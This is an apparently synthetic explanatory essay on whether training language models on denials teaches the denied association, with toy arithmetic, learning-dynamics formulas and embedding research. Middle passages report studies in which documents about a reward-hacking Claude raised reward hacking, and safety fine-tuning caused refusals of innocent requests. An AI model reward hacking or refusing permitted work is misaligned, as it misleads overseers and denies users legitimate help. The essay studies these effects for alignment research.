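# Next-token prediction and negated training sentences: does "X does not do Y" teach a model to link X with Y?

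## What does the association argument claim?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Most of its training is next-token prediction, in which the model is given the opening of a text from a very large body of writing and has to give a high probability to whatever comes next. The association argument starts from the fact that a training sentence of the form "X does not do Y" has the same content words as "X does Y" and differs only in a negation marker, a word or affix such as "not", "never" or "n't" that reverses the meaning of a sentence. According to the argument, training on the denial therefore mainly strengthens the link between X and Y, even though the writer wanted to separate them.

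In the association argument, "strengthens the link" can mean several things, some of them harmless. Whether training on negated sentences has any of these effects depends on how the training works.

### Next-token prediction

Before a model can process a text, a program splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list. Suppose the training text contains "A zorb can not swim", a sentence about an invented animal, and for simplicity that each word is one token. At every position, the model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token on the list comes next, and these probabilities add up to 100%. After "A zorb can", it might give 6% to "be", 2% to "not" and 0.5% to "swim", and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens.

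Training then compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next. The penalty at each position, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. Leaving aside the opening "A", the loss for the whole sentence is:

loss = −ln p(zorb | A) − ln p(can | A zorb) − ln p(not | A zorb can) − ln p(swim | A zorb can not)

Here p(swim | A zorb can not) is the probability the model assigns to "swim" after "A zorb can not". If that probability is 0.02, the last term is about 3.9. At 0.10 the term falls to 2.3, and at a probability of 1 it would be zero. A training step slightly changes the model's parameters, its millions or billions of adjustable numbers, to lower the loss.

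The formula has no term for truth. A true sentence and a false one get the same treatment. It also has no term for p(swim | A zorb can), the probability of "swim" after the affirmative wording, so whatever happens to that probability is a side effect. Side effects are to be expected, because all sentences share the same parameters. The numbers that represent "zorb" come into play wherever the word turns up, and the numbers that help to predict "swim" serve every text about swimming. A step that makes "swim" likelier after "A zorb can not" will therefore usually shift its probability after "A zorb can" as well. That shift is the spillover:

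spillover = p(swim | A zorb can) after the step − p(swim | A zorb can) before it

Spillover can be positive, negative or close to zero. The association argument needs it to be positive, and large enough to matter.

### The argument in steps

With these pieces in place, the argument looks like this:

1. Next-token prediction rewards a model for giving high probability to the words in a text. The loss has no separate term for whether a statement is true, or whether its writer affirms or denies it.
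2. "A zorb can swim" and "A zorb can not swim" have the same content words in the same order. They differ only in "not".
3. The same parameters process both sentences. A training step that makes "swim" likelier after "A zorb can not" therefore also makes it likelier after "A zorb can".
4. "Not" occurs with every sort of subject and verb, so one more occurrence teaches the model little about zorbs. What the model picks up about zorbs is mostly their connection with swimming.
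5. Therefore, training on "A zorb can not swim" mainly strengthens the link between zorbs and swimming.

Premise 2 is plainly true. Premise 1 is also true, but it supports the argument less than it seems to. "Not" is a token too, and it is part of the context for every token after it. If the text continues "A zorb can not swim, so the keeper put a fence around the pond," a model that ignored "not" would give the fence a lower probability, and its loss would be higher. Over a large body of writing, next-token prediction therefore rewards a model for using negation, at least where later words depend on it, even if the loss has no added term for truth.

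The argument depends mainly on premises 3 and 4, which are both empirical. Premise 3 fails if the model's internal state after "can not" differs so much from its state after "can" that changing one prediction barely affects the other. It also leaves out an opposing effect, since the same sentence trains the model to predict "not" after "A zorb can", which makes "swim" less likely in that position. Premise 4 fails if a model can store the denial as a unit, so that what it learns about zorbs is that they cannot swim.

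The word "mainly" in the conclusion also implies a comparison. If training on the denial makes "swim" much more probable after "A zorb can not" but only slightly more probable after "A zorb can", the model has learned the denial, along with a weak association between zorbs and swimming. The argument holds in full only if the two increases are similar in size.

### Earlier statements of the idea

The closest early statement of the argument seems to be in Kassner and Schütze (2019), *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*. They tested several models of the time on gaps such as "Birds cannot ___" and concluded that the models mostly chose the missing word by how often it appears alongside the subject (co-occurrence) and ignored the negation. In their example, the models linked "Quran" with "religious" whether or not the sentence contained "not".

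That remark is about a "not" in the question, and it does not imply the association argument, which is about a "not" in the training text. A model might complete "Birds cannot ___" wrongly because it was trained on few negated sentences about birds and many affirmative ones. Kassner and Schütze suggested a similar explanation, that negated sentences are much rarer in training text. If that is the explanation, training on more negated sentences would help, which is nearly the opposite of what the association argument predicts.

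Enkhbayar (2025) argues in *Learning from Negative Examples* that models learn what tends to follow a context, not why it appeared there, so training text included as a warning works as an example to follow. To test this, Enkhbayar fine-tuned (further trained) a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, on insecure code wrapped in warnings such as "DO NOT USE". The model then wrote insecure code in 76.7% of its outputs, compared with 83.3% after training on such code without warnings and 16.7% before any fine-tuning.

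The experiment is good evidence that a warning does not keep the content out of a model's output, but poor evidence that a model turns denials into assertions, because every output of the warning-trained model also contained the warning. This is like a model learning to write "A zorb can not swim", exactly as in its training text. Insecure code remains insecure when the warning is copied with it, but a model that copies a whole denial is still denying the claim.

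In a variant of the same experiment that was closer to ordinary prose, Enkhbayar trained the model on written descriptions of security flaws, with no insecure code in them. The model then produced insecure code 33.3% of the time, twice the starting rate. All six rates in this comparison, which run from 10.0% to 83.3%, correspond to whole numbers out of 30, so the increase may be from five outputs to ten, which chance could easily produce. Enkhbayar also notes that the models had at most three billion parameters and that nobody had tested the effect outside code.

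Neither work deals with text about how AI systems behave. The association argument about such text is a reconstruction that combines Kassner and Schütze's observation about co-occurrence with Enkhbayar's claim about warnings.

### Accessibility, assertion and judgement

Suppose the argument is right and training on "A zorb can not swim" does strengthen the link. At least three different things could follow.

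The mildest claim is that swimming becomes more accessible, meaning that it comes up more often when someone mentions zorbs. To test this, one could ask a model to write freely about zorbs before and after training, and count the references to swimming, including denials such as "Zorbs are hopeless swimmers". A second copy of the model, trained on "A zorb can not whistle", would serve as a control. If the first copy mentions swimming more often than the second, that supports the claim. If they mention it equally often, that refutes it. Greater accessibility would not be an error. A person who has just heard that zorbs cannot swim also has swimming in mind, and a model could hardly reproduce the fact without some such link.

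A stronger conclusion is that the model asserts that zorbs can swim. We can test this by looking at what the model writes after "A zorb can", or in reply to "What can a zorb do?" The argument's version of this conclusion requires positive spillover, but spillover alone is not enough. If training raises the probability of "swim" after "A zorb can" from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand, there is spillover, but the model will still almost never write the sentence. A clear rise in affirmative statements over the control would support the conclusion, preferably a rise close to that in a third copy trained on "A zorb can swim". If the model answers "It can't swim" after training on the denial, that counts against the conclusion, no matter how often it mentions swimming.

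The last possibility is that the model judges the claim true. To test this, one asks both whether zorbs can swim and whether zorbs are unable to swim, because some models tend to answer "yes" to any question. If the model answers "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second more often than the control does, the result supports this possibility. Correct answers to both questions refute it. This differs from assertion because a model might complete "A zorb can" with "swim" and still answer "no" when asked whether zorbs can swim.

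These measures have given different results in practice. Kassner and Schütze trained BERT, an early language model that fills gaps in sentences rather than predicting the next token, from scratch on artificial sentences of the form "x is good" and "x is not bad", with equal numbers of affirmative and negated ones. BERT filled the gap correctly about 90% of the time on sentences from its training text, with or without "not", but only about 20% of the time on new sentences that followed from the same regularities. When they then fine-tuned it to label sentences as true or false, it labelled every new sentence correctly. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the fine-tuned model had explicit labels to learn from. Still, it would have been wrong to conclude from the gap-filling results on new sentences alone that BERT could not learn negation.

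BERT could not have reached 90% on both kinds of sentence by pairing subjects with adjectives and ignoring "not", because the right adjectives after "x is" and "x is not" are opposites. It had stored the negation along with the words, at least for sentences in its training text.

### Training text about AI systems

The question matters in practice because developers now train models on statements about how AI systems behave, and many of these statements are denials. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character that the AI company Anthropic wants for its model Claude, and states that this description plays a crucial part in training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one way of using it, called synthetic document fine-tuning, in which the model is trained further on generated documents about the constitution and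 stories in which AIs behave well. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) generated training documents from a set of rules that includes "ChatGPT does not help anyone cause serious harm" and a rule never to game an evaluation. If the association argument holds in its strong forms, sentences like these teach models to link the names of AI systems with harm and cheating. Training text about AI behavior does influence models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added documents about well-behaved AIs to a model's training text, and its rate of choosing the misaligned option in test scenarios fell from 45% to 9%. The rate fell even though the documents mentioned the bad option when explaining why the AI had avoided it. But they also described good choices in affirmative terms, so the result doesn't show what the denials contributed.

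When X is the model itself, the model's behaviour is another outcome to consider, alongside accessibility, assertion and judgement. A model may correctly reproduce the statement that it does not cheat and still cheat. Kutasov and colleagues describe a version of this problem as a key risk of their method, in which a model memorises the constitution without internalising it.

The association argument is often confused with the "Waluigi effect", a different worry about the same text. The post *thoughts on the waluigi effect* summarises the effect as the idea that training a model to have a desirable property makes the opposite property easier to elicit. The proposed reasons are that stories pair heroes with villains, and that written rules often appear near someone breaking them. This reasoning requires a model that understands the rule and what tends to accompany rules in writing, whereas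 the association argument requires only shared words. For example, the sentence "ChatGPT is honest" contains no word for lying, so the association argument gives no reason to expect it to link ChatGPT with lying, but the Waluigi effect could still arise.

Others expect denials to help. The forum post *consider keeping your threat models private* suggests that public statements that models do not carry out certain threats "might be good for safety", drawing on a preliminary experiment by Hu, Wright and colleagues in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task by violating its intent. Hu and colleagues wrote one set of documents about a Claude that never does this and another about a Claude that often does, with similar frequencies of the relevant keywords in both. If only co-occurrence mattered, both sets should have changed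 models' behaviour in the same direction. In the largest model, however, reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the documents about a Claude that often reward hacks, and fell to 3.5% after training on those about a Claude that never does. Reasoning aimed at reward still became slightly more common after the "never" documents, rising from 0.5% to 2.2%. This could mean that denials make an idea more accessible without making a model act on it, but Hu and colleagues have a more ordinary explanation, which is that some of these documents stated outright that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward.

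## What does one training step on a negated sentence change?

Premise 3 of the association argument is that a training step on a denial also makes the affirmative wording more likely. Simple arithmetic shows that whether this holds depends on how strongly the model has learned to expect the word "not" and how much the two wordings have in common inside the model.

### The loss, token by token

A language model computes its probabilities from scores called logits, one for each token in its vocabulary. A training step on one position pushes the correct token's logit up by η times one minus that token's probability, where η is the step size. It pushes every other token's logit down by η times that token's own probability.

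In "A zorb can not swim", the loss terms for "zorb" and "can" make those words likelier where they stand and have little to do with swimming. The other two terms matter more:

- After "A zorb can", the right token is "not". With the probabilities from the earlier example, 2% for "not" and 0.5% for "swim", the step pushes "not" up by 0.98 and "swim" down by 0.005.
- After "A zorb can not", the right token is "swim". If its probability there is also 2%, the step pushes it up by 0.98.

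For the affirmative sentence, these two pushes work against each other. The first leaves less room for "swim" after "A zorb can", while part of the second may carry over to it. Writing the probability of the affirmative sentence as a product keeps the two effects apart:

p(swim | A zorb can) = (1 − p(not | A zorb can)) × (share of "swim" among continuations other than "not")

Suppose that, after many steps on the negated sentence, the probability of "not" has risen from 0.20 to 0.60, and the share of "swim" among the other continuations has risen from 0.10 to 0.14. The probability of "swim" after "A zorb can" was 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.080 and is now 0.40 × 0.14 = 0.056. The affirmative sentence has become less likely, even though training on the negated one raised the share of "swim" among the other continuations. The total probability of those continuations has halved, so the share of "swim" would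 have had to double, to 0.20, to keep the affirmative sentence as likely as before.

This protection is weak at the start of training. If one step raises "not" from 2% to 2.2%, the probability left for all other words shrinks by only about 0.2%, and a 0.2% relative rise in the share of "swim" among those words offsets that. The first few denials are therefore the most likely to produce positive spillover. The protection also depends on the question. "What can a zorb do?" calls for a list of abilities, where "not" rarely fits, so the share of "swim" matters more there than its overall probability. A model could become more likely to name swimming in such a list even as it becomes less likely to write "A zorb can swim" unprompted.

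The wording of the denial also matters, and spillover should be smaller for "does not" than for "can not". "A zorb can not swim" differs from its affirmative counterpart only by the word "not". The affirmative counterpart of "A zorb does not swim" is "A zorb swims", so the competition comes one word earlier, between "does" and "swims". Any effect must also carry over from "swim" to "swims", which is a different token.

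### A toy model of spillover

To see how much could carry over, consider a toy model that predicts only whether the next word is "swim". It has a list of features, such as "the sentence mentions a zorb" or "the sentence contains 'not'", with one weight for each. The logit z is the sum of the weights of all active features, and the probability is

p(swim) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose that k features are active under both wordings and another m are active only in the negated one. The loss on "A zorb can not swim" is −ln p(swim), and its slope with respect to every active weight is −(1 − p). A training step therefore adds the same amount, η(1 − p), to each active weight:

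rise in the logit after "A zorb can not" = (k + m) × η(1 − p)

rise in the logit after "A zorb can" = k × η(1 − p)

spillover ratio = k / (k + m)

With four shared features and one for "not", the ratio is 4/5, so the affirmative wording gets 0.8 of the increase. If "swim" starts at 2% under both wordings and η is 0.1, one step raises it to 3.2% after "A zorb can not" and 2.9% after "A zorb can". The association argument is strongest here, because a step on the denial raises the probability of "swim" nearly as much in the assertion. With four shared features and four for "not", the ratio is 0.5, and "swim" again rises to 2.9% after the affirmative wording but to 4.3% after the negated one.

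The toy model is only an illustration, with invented feature counts and no competition from "not". But it shows that a ratio of 0.8 would not mean the model had learned a strong link between zorbs in particular and swimming. Suppose "A wug can", about another invented animal, has three of the four shared features, all except the mention of a zorb. Its logit for "swim" gets 3/5, or 0.6, of the increase. So 0.6 of the 0.8 for "A zorb can" is a general rise in "swim" after phrases of this type, and only 0.2 is specific to zorbs. An experiment that measured "swim" after "A zorb can" without a comparison subject would make the new link look four times as strong as it is.

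### What contrasting sentences do

Suppose the training text also contains "A zorb can dig". The word after "A zorb can" is "dig", not "swim", so training on this sentence lowers each of the k shared weights by η times the current probability of "swim". At 2%, this decrease is about a fiftieth of the increase from the denial, but it grows as "swim" becomes more probable. If "swim" reaches 50% under both wordings, the changes to the shared weights from one denial and one sentence like "A zorb can dig" cancel out.

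The m weights that need "not" are inactive in "A zorb can dig", so they keep their whole increase. After that pair of sentences, the probability of "swim" is above 50% after "not" and still 50% without it. In the next pair, the denial raises the shared weights less, because the model now predicts "swim" better after "not", while the correction lowers them as much as before, so they fall overall. With enough such pairs, the model predicts "swim" after "A zorb can not" and something else after "A zorb can".

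Spillover of this kind is therefore temporary if the text contains suitable contrasts. Sentences about other animals correct the general weights, such as the one for "can", but not the weight for "zorb". If every document about zorbs contains only denials, nothing corrects that weight. This suggests that mentioning some things zorbs can do would help a model learn that they cannot swim.

### Why a model cannot treat "not" as one more word

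The toy model has a deeper limitation, which is that it adds up separate contributions from the subject and from "not". Consider a body of text in which people write that birds can fly and stones can not fly, and seldom the reverse. To fit it, "fly" must be likelier after "Birds can" than after "Birds can not", and likelier after "Stones can not" than after "Stones can". Let b and s be the contributions of "birds" and "stones" to the logit of "fly", a the contribution of affirmative wording and n that of "not". An additive model then needs both of these:

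b + a > b + n, which means a > n

s + n > s + a, which means n > a

To fit the text, "not" must lower the logit of "fly" for birds and raise it for stones. An additive model cannot do both, because in it "not" changes that logit by the same amount whatever the subject.

This is a version of the "exclusive or" (XOR) problem. A sentence fails to fit the text when it is about stones or contains "not", but not both. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, recounts that Minsky and Papert criticised the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1969 because it could not solve such problems. Networks with more than one layer can solve them.

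A model that fits the text needs an interaction, meaning that the effect of "not" on "fly" must depend on the subject. The model can store this interaction in several ways, which lead to very different spillover when it is first trained on "A zorb can not fly". Each design in the table can give "fly" a logit of +2 in the two common sentences and −2 in the two unusual ones. The table shows the changes from one training step on the new sentence, in units of the change to a single weight.

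| What the model stores for each subject | Change after "A zorb can not" | Change after "A zorb can" | Spillover ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weight for the subject, and an extra one for the subject with "not" | +2 | +1 | 0.5 |
| Separate weights for the subject with and without "not" | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| One weight, whose sign "not" reverses | +1 | −1 | −1 |

In the design in the last row, training on the denial has the effect its writer hoped for. To make "fly" more likely after "A zorb can not", the step lowers the weight for zorbs, which makes "fly" less likely after "A zorb can". So good performance on negated text shows that a model has some interaction, but not whether spillover is positive, zero or negative. That depends on how the model represents "not" internally, which researchers have to measure.

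### Interactions take longer to learn

Very small versions of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can lack the interactions they need. The post *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* describes an example in a single-layer model. When the model learns that "keep … in" often leads to "mind" and "keep … at" to "bay", it also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" likelier. This happens because the position after "in" or "at" collects information from "keep" that favours both "mind" and "bay". The post describes these errors as small. They have the same form as positive spillover from a denial, with "in" and "at" in place of "can" and "can not".

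Larger models can represent the necessary interactions but seem to learn them later. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, studied the order in which transformers learn different kinds of pattern. In the simplest kind, each context word contributes separately to the prediction, as in the additive toy model. In a more complex kind, the predicted word depends on two context words jointly, as "fly" depends on "stones" and "not".

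They first trained simplified transformers on artificial sequences in which tokens interact in groups of four. A one-layer model did no better than the best additive approximation. A three-layer model eventually learned the whole pattern, but its error levelled off twice, first at the best additive approximation and then at the best approximation with groups of three.

For natural language, they trained a small BERT-like model on Wikipedia articles and tested it on simplified copies of the text that each kept interactions only up to a certain size. For about the first 20 passes through the training text, the model did similarly well on all the copies. After about 60 passes, it stopped improving on the copies with only simple interactions but kept improving on those with complex ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the same order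 of learning in language models generally.

If this order holds for "not", a denial early in training should produce more spillover than the same denial later. But it may not hold, since Rende and colleagues measured interactions in general and did not single out negation. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks learn simple patterns first only because those patterns are frequent. If so, a model might learn quite early how "not" interacts with familiar verbs, because "not" is one of the most common words in English.

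Fine-tuning starts from the interactions a model has already learned, which should reduce spillover for familiar subjects. The effect is less clear for an invented name like "zorb". The model may apply a general rule for "not" at once, or it may have to build up the interaction for the new name from the additive part, as Rende and colleagues' models did when trained from scratch.

### The general formula

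The toy calculations are special cases of a formula that applies to any differentiable network. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyse how training on one example changes a model's predictions on another. For a single training position, the result is

change in log p(· | observed context) ≈ −η × A × K × G

For a small training step, the change in a log-probability is roughly its slope with respect to the parameters multiplied by the change in the parameters, which is −η times the slope of the loss. The log-probability and the loss both depend on the parameters through the logits, so the chain rule splits each slope at the logits, and grouping the pieces gives A, K and G. The remaining terms are proportional to η², so the formula is accurate for small steps and less informative about long training runs.

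G is the gap between the model's prediction and the training text. It has one entry for each token on the list, which is the token's probability, or that probability minus one for the right token. The minus sign in front of G turns these entries into the upward and downward pushes described above. As the model learns the sentence, G shrinks, and so does any effect that could carry over.

K, the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how similarly the logits in the training context and the observed context depend on the model's parameters. To compute it, one multiplies each parameter's sensitivities, meaning how much a small change in it shifts the logits in each context, and adds up the products over all parameters. If the two contexts depend on different parameters, K is zero and the training step doesn't change the logits in the observed context. If they depend on the same parameters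 in opposite directions, K is negative.

A accounts for probabilities adding up to 100%. It subtracts the probability-weighted average change over all tokens from each logit's change. Raising every logit by the same amount therefore changes no probabilities. If only the logit of "not" rises, the average rises too, so every other word loses some probability.

In the toy model, the sensitivity of the logit to a weight is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if it is not. K for "A zorb can" and "A zorb can not" is therefore k, the number of shared features, and K for "A zorb can not" with itself is k + m. The spillover ratio is the first divided by the second, k/(k + m). K generalizes the toy model's overlap from a handful of features to every parameter of the network. For the sign-reversing design in the table, the sensitivities are +1 and −1, so K is −1.

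The analogy is closer than it may look. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) splits K into two parts. The first is the dot product of the vectors that the model computes for the two contexts just before it predicts the next token. The dot product multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so if they contained only ones and zeros, it would equal the number of shared features. The second part comes from the parameters that produce these vectors and has no counterpart in the toy model.

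Each token in a sentence contributes one such product, and Ren and Sutherland add them up. When the training sentence is "A zorb can not swim" and the observed context is "A zorb can", two contributions matter most. One comes from the same context, "A zorb can", where the right token is "not". The other comes from "A zorb can not", where the right token is "swim", and K determines how much of it carries over. The sum includes both the competition from "not" and the carry-over from "swim", so one can calculate which is larger.

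For a rough answer, suppose that K is a single number for each pair of contexts, that "A zorb can" has an overlap of 1 with itself and r with "A zorb can not", and that the remaining probability is spread thinly over many words. With the starting probabilities from the earlier example, the formula gives

change in log p(swim | A zorb can) ≈ η × (0.975r − 0.021)

An overlap of just over 0.02 makes the spillover positive. Later in training, "not" might have a probability of 60% and "swim" 5.6% after "A zorb can", while "swim" has 50% after "A zorb can not". The change is then about η × (0.47r − 0.29), and the spillover is positive only if the overlap exceeds roughly 0.6. These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on their exact values. Premise 3 is easy to satisfy in the first steps on a denial and becomes harder to satisfy as the model learns to expect "not".

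K is hard to predict from the wording of two sentences. It adds up contributions from every layer, and *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) notes that large opposing contributions may cancel. One layer could therefore treat "can swim" and "can not swim" alike while another separates them, so that training on one has little overall effect on the other. K also changes during training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) tracked how much different classes of token affect one another in the Pythia language models, and found changes over training that an analysis of the finished model would miss.

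### Spillover in trained models

Ren illustrates the formula with a network that recognises handwritten digits. One step on a picture of a 4 made the network more likely to label a picture of a 9 as "4", but hardly affected its answer for a 0. K reflects how similar the two pictures are, and a 4 looks more like a 9 than like a 0.

In the same thesis, Ren fine-tuned language models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on answers to 5,000 prompts and tracked the probability of other answers. The trained answers became more likely throughout. Rephrased versions of them became more likely at first, then less likely. Ren explains this by two opposing effects. Training on similar text raises the probability of the rephrased answers, but this effect fades as G shrinks, while the requirement that probabilities add up to 100% pushes it down. Answers with shuffled words became less likely from the start.

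That last result is evidence against the simplest version of the association argument. A scrambled answer has exactly the same words as the original, so if shared words were enough to raise a sentence's probability, the scrambled answer's probability should have risen too. But inserting "not" changes a sentence far less than shuffling it does, so the probability of an affirmative sentence may rise and then fall, as it did for the rephrased answers. The arithmetic for "not" also suggests this pattern.

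Training on one sentence can spill over to another with similar wording but a different meaning. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, studied why models that learn to refuse harmful requests also refuse innocent ones like "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. Two of the models then resisted more than 90% of harmful requests and the smallest more than 75%, but the refusal rate for innocent requests that sounded harmful rose above 20%. K between the two kinds of request was already high when fine-tuning began and stayed high throughout.

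To reduce it, Lu and colleagues added a stage before the safety training that pushed apart the model's internal representations of the two kinds of request. The model then refused fewer innocent requests and still resisted most of the harmful ones. This fits the reasoning about contrasts, since the models learned to separate the two kinds of request from training on the difference between them but not from fine-tuning on refusals alone. Lu and colleagues' overlap measure divides K by the observed request's overlap with itself, so it corresponds to r in the estimate above. The toy model's ratio is slightly different because it divides by the training sentence's overlap with itself. With four shared features and one for "not", r would be 1 and the ratio 0.8.

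Carry-over can extend well beyond similar sentences. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time, each with one of twelve keywords in an unusual or ordinary setting. After training on a text that associated joy with the colour vermilion, a model also described sand, polluted water and human skin as "vermilion". Three presentations of a text were enough to produce this effect. It was strong mainly when, before training, the model had given the keyword a probability below one in a thousand in that text.

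G does not explain this threshold. The upward push is 0.999 for a word with a probability of one in a thousand and 0.9 for a word with a probability of one in ten, so a single step pushes both almost equally. A rarer word's probability does have to rise further before the model has learned the text, and in Google's PaLM 2 the keyword's spread increased as the model learned the text. But this did not happen in the Gemma and Llama models, and Sun and colleagues say they don't know the mechanism. They also found that discarding the largest 8% of parameter changes reduced the spread in PaLM 2 by a median of 96% while the model still learned the text.

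None of these texts was designed to test negation. If the result extends to denials, training on a surprising one such as "A zorb can not yodel" would make the model mention yodelling more often for all sorts of animals. Y would be more accessible in general rather than linked to X, so yodelling would become more likely for the wug by a similar amount.

The most direct evidence on negation comes from Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* They used two editing methods to change single facts in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2-7B, for instance by making Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria. Both models then also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The more an edit raised the log-probability of the answer in the affirmative sentence, the more it raised it in the negated one, in an almost linear relationship. The gradients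 for the two sentences, which give the direction in which a training step would move the parameters, were very similar. (The paper's abstract attributes the failures on negation to low gradient similarity, but its results section reports the opposite, and only high similarity fits the rise in both sentences.)

Qin and colleagues trained on assertions and tested on denials, whereas the association argument concerns the effect of training on denials on assertions. For small steps the order makes little difference, because the similarity of two gradients is the same in either direction. If a step on "is a citizen of Syria" makes "Syria" more likely after "is not a citizen of", then a step on the denial also makes "Syria" more likely after "is a citizen of". Premise 3 therefore probably held in these two models for the final word of the sentence. But the test supplied the words "is not a citizen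 of", so it left out the competition from "not". Both models are also several years old, and newer ones may represent the two sentences less similarly.

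## What does the closeness of antonyms in word embeddings show?

An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers, that represents a word or a longer piece of text. In most word embeddings, the vectors of opposites such as "hot" and "cold" lie close together, but this closeness reflects a different relationship between words from the one the association argument depends on. The closeness seems to offer older and simpler evidence for the argument because, if training on ordinary text barely separates a word from its opposite, such training might do no better with a sentence and its negation.

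### How static embeddings are learned

A static word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, learned from the words that surround it. It is based on the linguist Zellig Harris's distributional hypothesis, which *Antonym vs Synonym Distinction using InterlaCed Encoder NETworks (ICE-NET)* (Ali, Hu and colleagues, 2024) quotes as "words that occur in the same contexts tend to have similar meanings".

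The best-known method is skip-gram with negative sampling, part of the word2vec software. It moves a window along the text and pairs each word with the words near it. Every word has two vectors, one for when it is the word in the middle (w) and one for when it is part of the context (c). From these the model computes the probability that a pair really came from the text:

p(real pair) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·c))

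Here w·c is the dot product of the two vectors. Training raises it for every pair in the text. For each pair, training also draws k context words at random and lowers their dot products with w.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where these pushes balance. Suppose the two words occur together N times, and their separate frequencies would lead us to expect E times by chance. With x for the dot product, the upward pushes add up to N / (1 + e^x) and the downward ones to kE / (1 + e^(−x)). They are equal when e^x = N / (kE), which gives

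w·c = ln(N / E) − ln k

The term ln(N / E) is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. It is zero if they occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if more often. The result assumes vectors long enough to fit every pair separately, so it holds only approximately in practice.

The formula depends only on how often words appear near each other. If chance predicts that "zorb" and "swim" will share a window once and they do so 20 times, their PMI is ln 20, or about 3.0, whether the sentences affirm or deny that zorbs can swim. "Not" is also counted as a context word, but the counts don't record which word it negates. "A zorb can not swim but can dig" and "A zorb can swim but can not dig" contain the same words, so a window that covers the whole sentence produces the same pairs from both.

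In a narrow window, "not" does have an effect, but only because it takes up space. Levy and Goldberg used a window of two words on each side. That window pairs "zorb" with "swim" in "A zorb can swim", but in "A zorb can not swim" the two words are three places apart, so they are not paired.

For static embeddings with a reasonably wide window, the association argument is close to correct. Each sentence saying that zorbs do not swim strengthens the link between "zorb" as a word and "swim" as its context, just as an assertion would. But the closeness of antonyms is a different quantity, the similarity between two word vectors.

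### Why antonyms end up close together

People who look up similar words in an embedding usually discard the context vectors and compare the word vectors with each other. The common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Two word vectors tend to be similar if the words keep the same company. (Levy and Goldberg call this intuitive, but know of no formal proof that skip-gram training guarantees it.)

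*A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (Tosun, Ezerceli and colleagues, 2026) uses "the water is hot" and "the water is cold" to illustrate the problem. The words around "hot" and "cold" are identical, so training pulls both vectors towards the same context vectors. This would happen even if "hot" and "cold" never appeared in the same sentence.

*Antonym-Synonym Classification Based on New Sub-space Embeddings* (Ali, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of this effect from GloVe, another static method based on co-occurrence counts. The nearest neighbours of "small" include its synonyms "tiny" and "little", its antonyms "large" and "big", and also "very" and "some", which are neither.

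Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu (2016), in *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction*, tested how well ordinary word vectors distinguish synonyms from antonyms. They ranked 2,100 word pairs, half synonyms and half antonyms, by cosine similarity within each word class. They scored the rankings by average precision, which is 1 if all the synonyms come first and about 0.5 if the order is random. Co-occurrence vectors from 14.5 billion tokens of web text scored only 0.55 to 0.62.

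They then added what they call lexical contrast, which uses lists of synonyms and antonyms from two dictionaries to give more weight to context words that a word shares with its synonyms but not with its antonyms. For example, "conception" occurs with "formal" and its synonyms but not with "informal", so it gets a high weight for "formal". "Issue" occurs with both and gets a weight near zero. Average precision rose to between 0.66 and 0.76. Nguyen and colleagues do not mention removing the test pairs from the dictionary lists, so part of the gain may come from test pairs that were in those lists.

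In 2016, Mrkšić and colleagues introduced counter-fitting, which adjusts word vectors after training to push antonyms apart and pull synonyms together. Tosun and colleagues point out that it, too, depends on ready-made word lists.

Samenko, Tikhonov and Yamshchikov (2020), in *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings*, found that text itself contains information that distinguishes antonyms from synonyms, so the distinction doesn't have to come from a dictionary. They trained a small network to map ordinary word vectors into a new space in which synonyms are close and antonyms far apart, and tested it on words that were not in its training pairs. A classifier told synonyms from antonyms correctly 65% to 73% of the time with the original vectors and 75% to 88% with the mapped ones. They don't give the share of synonyms among the test pairs, so these figures are easier to compare with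 each other than with chance.

The map still needed labelled examples for training, but its only information about a new word was the word's ordinary vector, so that vector must already have contained some of the contrast. This makes sense because opposites share many contexts but not all. Both hot and cold water can fill a glass, but only hot water scalds. Cosine similarity adds up all the dimensions of the vectors, so the many shared contexts outweigh the few that differ.

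### From opposite words to negated sentences

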